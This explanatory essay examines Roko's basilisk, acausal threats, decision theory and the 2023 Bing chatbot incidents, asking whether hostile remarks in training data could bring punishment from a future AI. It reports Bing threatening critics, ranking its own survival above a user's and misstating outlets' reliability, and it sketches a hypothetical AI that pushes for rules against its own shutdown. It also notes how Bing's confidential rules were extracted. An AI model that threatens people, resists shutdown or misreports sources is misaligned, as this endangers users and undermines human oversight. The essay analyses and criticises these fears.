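# Threats of Punishment by Future AI for Hostile Remarks in Its Training Data

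## What are an acausal threat and a training record?

Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT on very large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Some of that text is rude about AI, and some people fear that a future AI could retaliate against the writers. Their reasoning is a variation on Roko's basilisk, an argument that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Roko argued that a future AI would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it.

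Another LessWrong user, Yitz, described having this fear in *I Am Scared of Posting Negative Takes About Bing's AI*. Yitz had no access to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine but had read conversations in which it seemed to get "upset" when users showed it the online records of its critics. Yitz would start typing tweets critical of the chatbot and then delete them, partly out of worry that "some future AI" would do something about them. The worry persisted even though Yitz thought this behaviour irrational and knew that the Bing chatbot would pose no problem unless Yitz prompted it with a record of the criticism.

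Jokier forms of the same worry are fairly common. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people, which TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported, 12% of respondents put their politeness to AI down to the possibility of a robot uprising. In an undated poll, Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39% expected their past behaviour towards AI to count "somehow" one day. (Both are commercial polls, and "somehow" covers a great deal.)

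Whether Yitz had any reason to delete the tweets depends partly on what a threat is and partly on how a tweet gets to a model.

### Threats and what makes them credible

*Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on someone who goes against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to someone who goes along with them. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, drew an important distinction that these definitions leave out. Some so-called threats only report what the speaker would want to do anyway, and Schelling preferred to call these warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because when the moment comes he would rather not.

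Ordinary blackmail illustrates the difficulty with threats proper. Suppose a blackmailer wants $5,000 to keep a photograph private. Publishing it would do the victim $50,000 worth of harm, but it would bring the blackmailer nothing, and the risk of arrest would make it cost him, say, $1,000. Once the victim refuses, the blackmailer can't get the $5,000 whatever he does, so he drops the matter and loses nothing rather than publish and lose $1,000. A victim who can work this out in advance refuses to pay.

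Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reached this result in a formal model, in which a threatener cannot extract any money if carrying out the threat is costly and he cannot bind himself to do it. They also considered a blackmailer who would profit from carrying out the threat, for example by selling the photograph to a newspaper. The victim then has every reason to believe he will publish it, but the blackmailer cannot bind himself to hold back after he has been paid. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, he publishes and the victim pays nothing. A stream of payments can restrain him only if the game has no last round, because publishing would end future payments.

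A credible threat, then, is one that the target has good reason to think the threatener will carry out if the target refuses the demand. Credibility in this sense is still not quite enough to make paying worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of publication if the victim refuses and *q* the chance if he pays. Paying makes sense only if

(*p* − *q*) × $50,000 > $5,000,

that is, if paying lowers the chance of publication by more than ten percentage points. A blackmailer who will certainly publish either way has no hold on anyone, however bad the photograph is.

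A blackmailer can make a threat credible through precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would otherwise have no reason to perform when the time comes. Schelling described several methods. The blackmailer can stake their reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. They can also give up control altogether, like a driver who is going too fast to stop and so leaves the other driver to swerve. A blackmailer can also bluff, for instance by pretending to crave revenge.

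If the commitment works, the threatener never has to act on it. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a commentary on Schelling's book, notes that the maker of a successful promise, by contrast, must then keep it. Threats therefore burden the threatener mainly when they fail, and a threatener would most like the target to believe the threat without having to commit to carrying it out.

Schelling argued that a threat works only if the threatener commits himself before the target acts and the target learns of the commitment. Being unreachable may therefore be enough to deter a threat. A kidnapper, for example, cannot collect a ransom from relatives he cannot contact. Someone who acted before the threat was made is safer still, because the threatener has no commitment to honour and nothing to gain.

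### Choosing when someone has already predicted the choice

An acausal threat is supposed to work without the message that Schelling's threateners send. The idea makes sense only in light of a dispute in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The dispute usually starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take both boxes or only box B.

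Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the chance that box B is full is *f*, taking only box B is worth *f* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *f* is, so CDT recommends taking both. The predictor foresees this, and the CDT agent typically gets $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one had taken only box B would mean a 99% chance of $1 million, worth $990,000 in expectation. Learning that one had taken both boxes would mean a 1% chance of $1 million plus the certain $1,000, worth $11,000 in expectation. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B, and with these sums it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

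Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, developed FDT with Nate Soares as a successor to his earlier timeless decision theory (TDT), which Roko had used in his argument. Under FDT, too, the agent should leave box A, but because the predictor modelled how the agent decides. If the agent's reasoning leads it to take both boxes, her model almost certainly produced the same result yesterday, and the other box is empty.

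Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will show the same answer for that sum, because both compute the same function. A good prediction is linked to the choice it predicts in the same way. The link weakens as the predictor's model gets worse, just as it would if one calculator were faulty.

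The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy produces the same split without a predictor. An agent and her copy are in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 0.

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on the other room. If the copy cooperates, defecting gets her 15 instead of 10, and if the copy defects, it gets her 1 instead of 0. She defects, and so does the copy, by the same reasoning, so they get 1 each. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that the copy is cooperating too. An FDT agent cooperates because both rooms run the same procedure, so the only possible results are 10 each if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 each if it outputs "defect".

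So far EDT and FDT look like two routes to the same advice. Yudkowsky and Soares separate them with the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking, and 99% of the time it also gives them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Standard EDT tells her not to smoke, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. CDT and FDT both tell her to smoke. The lesion is not a model of her reasoning, and it would be there or not be there whatever she concluded. (Some refined versions of EDT also smoke, but they then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

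Precommitment shows the same difference. A CDT agent who could commit to taking one box before the predictor studies her would do so, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would not commit to avoiding smoking, since that would do nothing for her health. An FDT agent does not need to commit in advance in Newcomb's problem, because she takes one box anyway and the predictor can foresee this.

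Defenders of CDT usually answer that one-boxers get the million dollars because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They add that one can invent a predictor to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, not to the rule the agent follows, and that anyone can take one box. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% of them favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

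Acausal reasoning means making a decision based on how it correlates with another agent's behavior, or how that agent predicts it, when the decision cannot cause what that agent does. Acausal blackmail is a threat that no one sends and that works only because the target predicts what the threatener would do. In terms of Newcomb's problem, the person alive today is the predictor, who acts first on a guess about the AI. The AI is the agent in front of the boxes, who acts later. Punishing someone would be like leaving the $1,000 on the table, because the AI would give something up after the prediction had already had its effect.

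### How a remark reaches a model

In the training-data version of Roko's argument, the offence is a hostile remark about AI, and the evidence is the text on which the AI was trained. A person's training record is whatever they wrote that ended up in that text. Remarks can also reach a model by other routes, which differ in how much information about the author reaches the model too.

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) so that the actual continuation becomes more likely. The program repeats this across the whole collection. The result is a set of parameters, with no archive of the documents and no index that pairs remarks with their authors. One tweet changes the parameters by a minute amount, and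 billions of other texts change them too. An author's name can affect the parameters only if it appeared in the text, and the model is most likely to connect a name with a remark when many documents repeated the two together, as with a celebrity's widely quoted insult.

Fortune (2022) reported on a bot trained on almost entirely hostile text. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert and YouTuber, trained it on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. When he let the bot post there, it repeated the board's toxic language well enough to fool many readers. The bot had picked up a manner of speaking from text that contained very little information about who had said what, because most people on 4chan post without a name.

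Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. This set may include example answers written by staff, ratings of the model's replies, and sometimes conversations with users. Fine-tuning again changes the model's parameters. If someone insults a chatbot and the developer includes that conversation, whether an account name is included with it depends on how the developer prepares the data. A user who only clicks a thumbs-down contributes a rating, which contains even less information about them.

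Retrieval does not change a model's parameters. While a model is in use, software can fetch documents, such as search results, and place them in the model's input next to the user's question. While a document is in the input, the model has access to its exact text, including the author's name, the date and anything else on the page. The reactions that unsettled Yitz occurred when users prompted the Bing chatbot with people's online records. Software can retrieve a post even if no developer ever trained a model on it. Deleting a post prevents later retrieval, unless someone kept a copy, but does not affect a model that has already trained on it.

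Some chatbots also have a stored memory. Software saves notes on a user's past conversations, or the conversations themselves, and adds them to the input when that user returns. This record is tied to an account, which may not carry a real name, and is normally used only in that user's own sessions. People have also built memories by hand. A commenter on Yitz's post described Reddit users who were upset that Bing could not remember them and posted their conversations online under recognisable keywords, so that Bing could read them at the start of each new conversation.

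The television writer Rob Long joked in the Washington Examiner's *AI revenge* that newer systems would one day go through the "indelible record" of his swearing at Siri and Alexa. A later model could do that only if someone kept the logs and gave it access to them, which would be retrieval. Long's swearing would affect the model's parameters only if a developer had also trained it on the logs.

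## What did Roko argue in 2010, and how was it received?

Roko's post was about how much people should give to work on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. It had nothing to do with rude remarks. Some LessWrong readers donated to the site's parent organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which wanted to make sure that the first superintelligent AI would have good goals. On 22 July 2010 Roko wrote about donors who felt torn between this cause and the people they loved. The next day he posted *Solutions to the Altruist's Burden*, which contained the argument.

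Part of Roko's argument was already in circulation. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* (2021), a long and mostly mocking account of the affair, traces the idea of acausal blackmail to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, who presented it as a consequence of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Roko applied the idea to a particular plan for AI and a particular group of victims.

### The argument in steps

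Roko was writing for people who shared most of his assumptions, and he left several of them unstated. Written out in full, the argument needs at least six premises:

1. If all goes well, a superintelligent and benevolent AI will one day run the world.
2. That AI will want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, many of whom it could have saved, and until it exists some other catastrophe could prevent it from ever existing.
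3. It reasons acausally, so it takes into account how people act on their predictions of its behaviour, even if they do so before it exists.
4. Some people alive in 2010 can foresee all this, and their donations can make such an AI likelier.
5. If those people expect punishment for giving too little, they will give more.
6. The AI judges its policies by their total effect on everyone, so it will accept the suffering of some donors in exchange for a large enough benefit to others.

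Roko argued in 2010 that a future AI might have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risk but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it.

Roko wrote that the AI "may" have "precommitted" to punishing people. He called this an "ominous possibility", and he addressed part of the post to readers who thought it only 1% likely. "Precommitted" has to be read loosely, since an AI that does not exist yet cannot bind itself to anything. The argument requires that the AI will be the kind of agent that punishes, and that people can tell this in advance.

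Roko suggested that people who had ignored existential risk would enjoy the AI's paradise, while the less generous half of those trying to help might find it a "living hell". Giving more out of fear might not protect them either. Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned that way, presumably because threats work best on people who respond to them.

Donors who died before the AI arrived would not necessarily escape, because the AI might simulate them and punish the simulations. This threat could influence a living donor only if she cared about her simulation's suffering as she cares about her own. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky held that an exact enough copy of a person is that person, and many of the people the argument upset agreed with him. The threat of posthumous punishment is much weaker for anyone who rejects that view of identity.

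Roko also offered a way out, which his subtitle called the "quantum billionaire trick". Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko proposed that a donor could meet her obligation by buying a ticket and firmly intending to give any winnings to AI research, because she would then donate a large sum in the branches where she won. He answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was doing this himself.

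### An argument against building the AI

Roko had in mind the AI that the Singularity Institute was discussing. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, the AI would work out which wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on those. The extrapolation was meant to leave room for moral progress, because an AI that enforced the moral opinions of 2010 would also enforce the mistakes in them.

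Roko thought such an AI might turn out to be a ruthless utilitarian, willing to do anything to anybody if the total benefit was large enough. He wrote that the punishment would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

Many later retellings get Roko's position backwards. Rob Bensinger (2015), who worked for MIRI, tried to correct them in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He cited an exchange under the original post in which a commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Roko wanted the institute to replace CEV with something that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

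His reply creates a problem for his own argument, because he foresaw the threat before almost anyone and responded by objecting to the project. If the prospect of punishment makes people try to stop the AI, premise 5 is false and the AI has no reason to punish anyone. The threat makes sense only if most of the people who foresee it pay.

Bensinger thought the acausal part was a distraction. If the worry is that a utilitarian AI would commit atrocities for the greater good, a simpler example would do, such as whether it would push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. A commenter called V_V replied that Roko was targeting the combination of utilitarian goals and a decision theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Both were popular on LessWrong, and only the combination produces a threat against people who acted before the AI existed. V_V seems right. A utilitarian AI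 that used causal decision theory might do terrible things to people in its own time, but it would have no reason to punish the donors of 2010.

### Alice and Bob

A wiki article on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum simplifies the acausal part to a case with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice, who lives before Bob, knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not.

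Suppose the sum is $10,000, Bob's retaliation would be as bad for Alice as losing $50,000, and retaliating would cost Bob $100. Alice reads the code before Bob exists and sees that he will retaliate if she keeps the money, so she leaves him the $10,000. Bob has sent her nothing, and he never has to spend the $100.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will not retaliate. By the time he is running, Alice has either paid or not, and retaliating would cost him $100 and bring in no money. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

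If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he takes into account that Alice had, in effect, a copy of him in her head when she chose. Whatever he now decides to do to people who leave him nothing, her copy had already decided. If the decision is to retaliate, she foresaw it and left the money. If it is to let the matter drop, she foresaw that and left nothing. Bob seems to do better by being a Bob who retaliates, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem does better by being someone who leaves the $1,000 behind. (This assumes that Alice pays whenever she foresees retaliation. Against an Alice who never pays, the same policy only loses Bob $100.)

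Alice's knowledge of Bob's code serves the same purpose as a ransom note in an ordinary threat. It frightens her and gives Bob his motive to retaliate. If she knew only that some powerful program would exist one day, her choice could not vary with what Bob's code contains, because nothing that depends on the code would reach her. She would have no particular reason to pay. Bob could work out that she would have left the same amount whether or not he was the retaliating kind, so he would have no reason to spend the $100.

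This explains Roko's strange claim that the AI would single out people who had thought about the argument. They had the best chance of simulating the AI's code, as Alice simulates Bob's, while the threat could not influence people who had never considered the matter. It also explains why some readers felt that the post had put them in danger.

But Alice has the code and is certain that Bob will exist, while Roko's donors were guessing about a machine that nobody had designed. Yudkowsky later argued that no one, himself included, knew enough to be in Alice's position.

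### The deletion and the ban

Roko mentioned in the thread that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried by the idea "to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this and replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", followed by a passage in capital letters. His reasoning was close to the lesson of Alice and Bob. He wrote that a distant blackmailer can only gain a motive to carry out its blackmail if people think about it in sufficient detail, so they should avoid doing so and ignore any acausal blackmail they come across. On this view, Roko had been reckless to invite a whole forum to think about such a blackmailer. Yudkowsky added that he doubted whether anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail, and that he was not sure he did either.

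Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours, according to RationalWiki. In his notice, he blamed the post for "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and said he would delete any further comments on the topic. He did not ban Roko, who deleted his own posts and comments and left. Roko returned briefly in December 2010 and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the chance of harm at around one in 500.

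The idea still had no settled name, and people on LessWrong called the post "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original thread had compared the argument to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. Langford took the word from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Early in 2011 a LessWrong user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk", and others adopted the name. It fits because merely understanding the argument supposedly exposes a person to the threat.

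The ban lasted just over five years. Moderators removed discussion of the topic from old threads, leaving pages full of the words "comment deleted". One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time the moderators censored a post, hoping to get harmful regulation passed and so make the end of the world very slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never believed an AI acting on CEV would torture anyone, an idea he called "obviously wrong". He said he had shouted at Roko out of shock, because Roko believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured and had promptly published it. He said he had deleted the post because he feared that "some unknown variant" of the argument might work, and because reading about it could not do anyone any good. Bensinger also counted the nightmares among Yudkowsky's motives.

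Yudkowsky's 2010 comments fit most of this account, but he sounded less confident in them. In the deletion notice, he wrote that the post would have deserved removal even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". In his angry comment, he said that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. He evidently thought in 2010 that something close to Roko's argument might be dangerous, as he admits in the 2014 account.

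### What people later assumed

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". In July 2014, David Auerbach wrote in Slate that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the assumptions the basilisk requires. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki article, nobody who made this claim had offered any evidence for it except the moderation. The article also says that commenters on the original post mostly rejected the argument, reasoning that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had done.

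Neither side in this dispute is neutral. Bensinger worked for MIRI, and readers of his post credited him with the wiki article as well, so the post and the article are hardly independent. RationalWiki's editors, who had been feuding with Yudkowsky for years, say some commenters found the argument so compelling that they complained that reading it had put them at greater risk. They also say the deleted comments included "extensive refutation" of the idea. Everything the two sides have reported would be consistent with a thread in which a few people were frightened and most argued against Roko.

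The only figures come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Yes, but as a person who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Yes, without that qualification | 8.8% | 142 |

The survey's respondents selected themselves, and they answered after six years of publicity. The question was also about anxiety, which people can feel about an argument they think is bad. Yitz, for example, kept deleting tweets about Bing despite considering the habit irrational. The survey is decent evidence that the idea upset a minority of users, but poor evidence that they accepted it.

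A better criticism of LessWrong concerns the premises of Roko's argument. V_V argued that anyone who expected a very powerful AI with utilitarian goals and an acausal decision theory ought to find the argument "fundamentally correct", and that Yudkowsky's institute had more or less endorsed all three premises. RationalWiki makes a similar complaint. Bensinger replied that a decision theory can recommend taking one box without recommending that anyone give in to blackmail, and that the institute had never endorsed horrible punishments for people who failed to do their utmost. He admitted that nobody had formally proved which decision theories were vulnerable. Another commenter made the more modest charge that LessWrong users had not believed in the basilisk but had found it plausible when they should have found it ridiculous. This charge is much easier to defend, at least as a description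 of Yudkowsky in 2010.

Critics also assumed that Roko's argument was a device for raising money. Bensinger looked for an example of this and found that nobody had cited one. He blamed the mistake partly on the temptation to treat any strange idea as religious, and the argument does resemble a doctrine of hell. Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, studied the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning secular belief that takes a religious form. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on the blog network Freethought Blogs, described the argument as a threat that a benevolent AI makes to get people to build it, and left out Roko's objection. The blogger called the argument basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, and conceded that it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

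### The case against the moderators

Almost everyone involved now agrees that the deletion backfired. The ban made the idea famous, and for years it left RationalWiki as the main source of information about it. In *Todays xkcd*, a November 2014 LessWrong thread about a webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, V_V argued that Yudkowsky could not fairly complain if people had learned about it from a biased source, since he had kept them from reading about it on his own site. Other users were tired of the tone of Yudkowsky's replies. One suggested that he admit with some amusement that everybody had overreacted, and another proposed that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money.

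Bad publicity did less harm than the loss of public discussion. V_V pointed out that LessWrong was then the main forum for discussing how AI designs might go wrong, and that Roko believed he had found a catastrophic flaw in one. V_V argued that the sensible response was to examine the argument in public. If it failed, people could stop worrying, and if it held, everyone who might build such an AI needed to know. Bensinger replied that if the danger was real, Roko should have raised it in private first, and if it was not, little was lost by not discussing it. V_V did not think private channels would have worked. There was no secret mailing list of everyone who might one day build a powerful AI, and Roko had no particular reason to trust the institute to fix a flaw in its own plan.

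Bensinger's second point also doesn't account for the people who were already frightened, for whose sake even a bad argument was worth refuting. The moderators had deleted the counterarguments along with the argument. RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help because RationalWiki was about the only place that discussed the idea, and that they wrote a separate article on it in response.

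Bensinger called Yudkowsky's handling of the affair a bad strategy and said the continued ban was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. In an October 2015 post, he announced that the ban was over and directed readers to the new wiki article, which set out Roko's argument and the objections to it. The article was on the same site where Roko had first posted the argument.

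## How did the argument come to be applied to hostile remarks about AI?

Roko wrote about an AI that did not exist yet, so nobody could offend it. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that could look up what people had posted about it, and it sent threatening replies to some of those people. By the end of the month, people were publicly worrying about whether it was safe to be rude about AI.

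### What Bing's chatbot wrote about its critics

Microsoft announced the new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February and opened it to a limited group of users, according to Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat*. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, was the first to reveal that Bing's chatbot had the internal codename Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to produce what looked like its confidential rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter.

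TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. He had been joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of them. Bing's reply, which ended with a smiley face, listed his public personal details correctly and called him talented and curious, but also "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

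Other replies were blunter. Screenshots covered in Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* show the chatbot telling von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On 19 February Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shared a conversation in which Bing "looks through a user's tweets about Bing and threatens to exact revenge". The user was again von Hagen, and 91mobiles described it as a threat to leak personal information.

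Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot who had harmed it and what it wanted to do about it. It named Liu and von Hagen, and proposed suing such people or harming them "in retaliation, but only if they harm me first". When Piltch asked what it would like to do to Liu, a sentence along the lines of "I'll make him regret it" began to appear, but the software erased it before he could take a screenshot. Asked again, the chatbot said it was not allowed to harm anyone but that both students should apologise. It also generated plans to sue journalists, including Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who had reported that it declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife.

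It is unclear how much of this was a grudge. Piltch used no hacking tricks, but his first question assumed that someone had harmed the chatbot. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, published a more obviously staged example. Its author, Ben Thompson, got Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite in every way, then asked how that AI would "teach Kevin a lesson". The suggestions included giving Kevin Liu false information and insulting him. Because Sydney was built to continue text plausibly, it supplied the villain Thompson had asked for.

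In *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a caution from the AI alignment writer John Wentworth that a model can output a sentence about planning to kill someone without doing any such planning internally. Wentworth thought text that caused harm, or that the model had optimised to cause harm, would be much better evidence of misalignment. Most of the Bing screenshots showed no such text.

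In Piltch's account, the chatbot came closest to real harm when it made false claims about news outlets, rather than when it made threats. Ars Technica had reported that users could trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions. When Piltch asked about the article, the chatbot called it a hoax and called Ars Technica unreliable, citing Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that rates news sources, but the Ad Fontes page it linked to rated Ars Technica as reliable. The chatbot made the same false claim about the New York Times, which Ad Fontes had given 42.47 on a scale where anything above 40 is good. A search engine that misreports its critics' reliability could drive readers away from them, even if it has no desire for revenge.

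Microsoft blamed the strange behaviour mainly on very long conversations. It soon limited users to five messages per chat and fifty per day.

### Search results and training data

Bing's replies about von Hagen came from web search during the conversation. Ronacher (2023), in *I Think AI Would Kill my Wife*, quoted a reply that gave von Hagen's number of Twitter followers, 503, and mentioned his recent tweet about the rules. That tweet was less than a week old. A developer would have had to collect it, train the model on it and release the result within days, whereas a search engine can index a tweet within hours. (The training data for ChatGPT, by comparison, stopped in 2021.)

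So the incidents show that a chatbot could retrieve a named person's posts and produce hostile text about that person, but they aren't evidence that a model had learned in training who its critics were.

These incidents could still affect training, however. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, explained how in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in full. People posted Sydney's strangest replies online. When another user asked Sydney about itself, a search could bring those posts into the model's input, where they would encourage similar replies. Branwen expected the effect to outlast the product, because developers would train later models on the articles, tweets and screenshots too. Even if Microsoft deleted every mention of Sydney from its own training data, a search would bring the character back.

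Branwen was talking about a character, and a model can learn to play a resentful chatbot without learning whom to resent. Von Hagen, Liu and Roose might be exceptions, because so many reports mention them alongside Sydney.

### The post and its thread

Yitz's post about being scared to criticise Bing appeared on LessWrong on 17 February 2023, the day after the New York Times published Roose's conversation. Yitz wrote of having been "Basilisked", meaning that an AI had manipulated Yitz into behaviour that helped it and hurt humanity. "Manipulated" overstates what happened, since the chatbot had not asked Yitz for anything.

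Yitz also had an argument against the fear, which goes roughly like this:

- If a future AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers ought to want, then talking about misaligned AI will not anger it.
- If it is misaligned and able to act on its goals, everyone is doomed whatever they typed.
- In neither case does deleting a tweet make anyone safer, and people need to be able to discuss misalignment.

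One commenter made the second point by saying that everyone was going to die and Yitz wouldn't "die extra hard compared to everybody else". Another asked why a misaligned AI would necessarily kill everyone. This commenter suggested that it might spare its admirers, and said people already seemed to be starting to form AI cults.

This is a fair objection to Yitz's argument, which considers only a harmless AI and one that dooms everybody. The argument leaves out an AI with little power that is misaligned in some petty way, and a very powerful one that chooses its victims. In those cases a person's record could matter. The argument still narrows the fear a good deal, because the AI has to be bad enough to punish critics yet treat everyone else better.

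The discussion in the thread also moved from search to training. One commenter wrote that many people on Reddit had described being "basilisked" by Bing, and that some had turned the idea into a meme while others took it seriously. The commenter added that people didn't need to have read Roko to worry about angering an AI online "while that online data is used to train the AI". Yitz had mentioned a future AI and an online record in the post, but had not said how the AI would get that record.

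The thread also contains a concern about training data that is easy to confuse with this one but doesn't depend on AI punishing anyone. One commenter compared current chatbots to babies, who won't remember how people treated them but will still be shaped by it. The commenter planned to be kind to AI because people were now producing the training data for the first sentient artificial minds. They thought personal retaliation was unlikely, and were more troubled by the idea that it could be rational to appease a system that was neither sentient nor aligned. They compared this to praying to God out of fear of hell, and hoped to refuse on principle.

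Much later, someone found the thread while searching for Roko's basilisk and jokingly asked ChatGPT, with a grinning emoticon, why it should be worried too. ChatGPT listed reasons for an AI to help build the basilisk, including that this would place current systems "favorably within the anticipated power structure". The commenter didn't believe that ChatGPT could think or want anything, but argued more seriously that people could still program a system without desires to behave like the basilisk.

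### A version without acausal reasoning

Mowshowitz reprinted part of Yitz's post in a section called "Basilisks in the Wild". He noted that a post on the subject by someone he called Joscha was meant as a joke, but said that other people were already doing this "for real". He thought they did so because people often placate whoever has power or seems likely to get it. In his view, this gives the powerful more power, and thugs rose in the same way.

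He then told a story about a search engine not much more capable than Bing. It becomes the main way people look for information and reads the whole internet in real time. From the text it has learned that it is supposed to be nice to people who are nice to it and unpleasant to people who are not. Websites belonging to its admirers get more clicks. People and then companies notice this, so they praise the search engine in public and become scared to say anything negative about it.

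Eventually the praise turns into a social movement that shuns or punishes opponents. The search engine's chatbot outputs the opinion that there should be rules against modifying it or shutting it down, because its training text makes that opinion likely in such a conversation. Its supporters take up the cause, and people gradually lose control of the future to it.

Mowshowitz thought this scenario very unlikely, but it is interesting because it assumes so little. The search engine has no long-term goals and doesn't reason about people in the past. It treats critics worse now, and they can see this and adjust without having to predict the decision of a machine that doesn't exist.

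The story also fills the gap in Yitz's argument by describing an AI that is neither safe nor immediately fatal. People have an ordinary reason to be polite to it because they can see it reward and punish people. Someone who deletes a tweet out of fear of an AI that might exist in 2040 has no such evidence and needs a different argument.

### The argument in premises

Yitz described a fear and did not try to prove that it was justified. To turn it into an argument like Roko's, one needs something like these premises:

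1. A future AI will be able to harm particular people, and nobody will stop it.
2. Its training data will contain hostile remarks about AI, and it will be able to work out who wrote them.
3. It will be better off if people alive today write fewer hostile remarks.
4. Some of those people can foresee how it will treat hostile writers, and they will keep quiet if they expect punishment.
5. Like Roko's AI, it reasons acausally.
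6. What it gains from their silence is worth more to it than the cost of punishing those who speak anyway.

If all six hold, the AI has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes hostile writers, and people who can foresee this have a reason to keep quiet.

Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds, because training does not give a model an index of authors, and many authors use pseudonyms anyway. A very powerful AI might still identify them by searching old archives and matching writing styles, but it would then be relying mostly on the archives rather than on its training. Such retrieval is the more plausible way to identify an obscure critic. This version of the argument is named after training data because people fear that their words are already "inside" the AI.

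A bigger problem with premise 3 is that it's hard to say what the AI would gain from less hostility. Public hostility might lead to stricter laws that delay the AI or limit what it can do. Or perhaps friendlier training text would give it goals that it is later glad to have. Either might be true of public opinion as a whole, but one person's tweet barely affects that. If the AI is benevolent, hostile remarks could easily help it, since criticism of bad systems is part of how people might end up with a good one.

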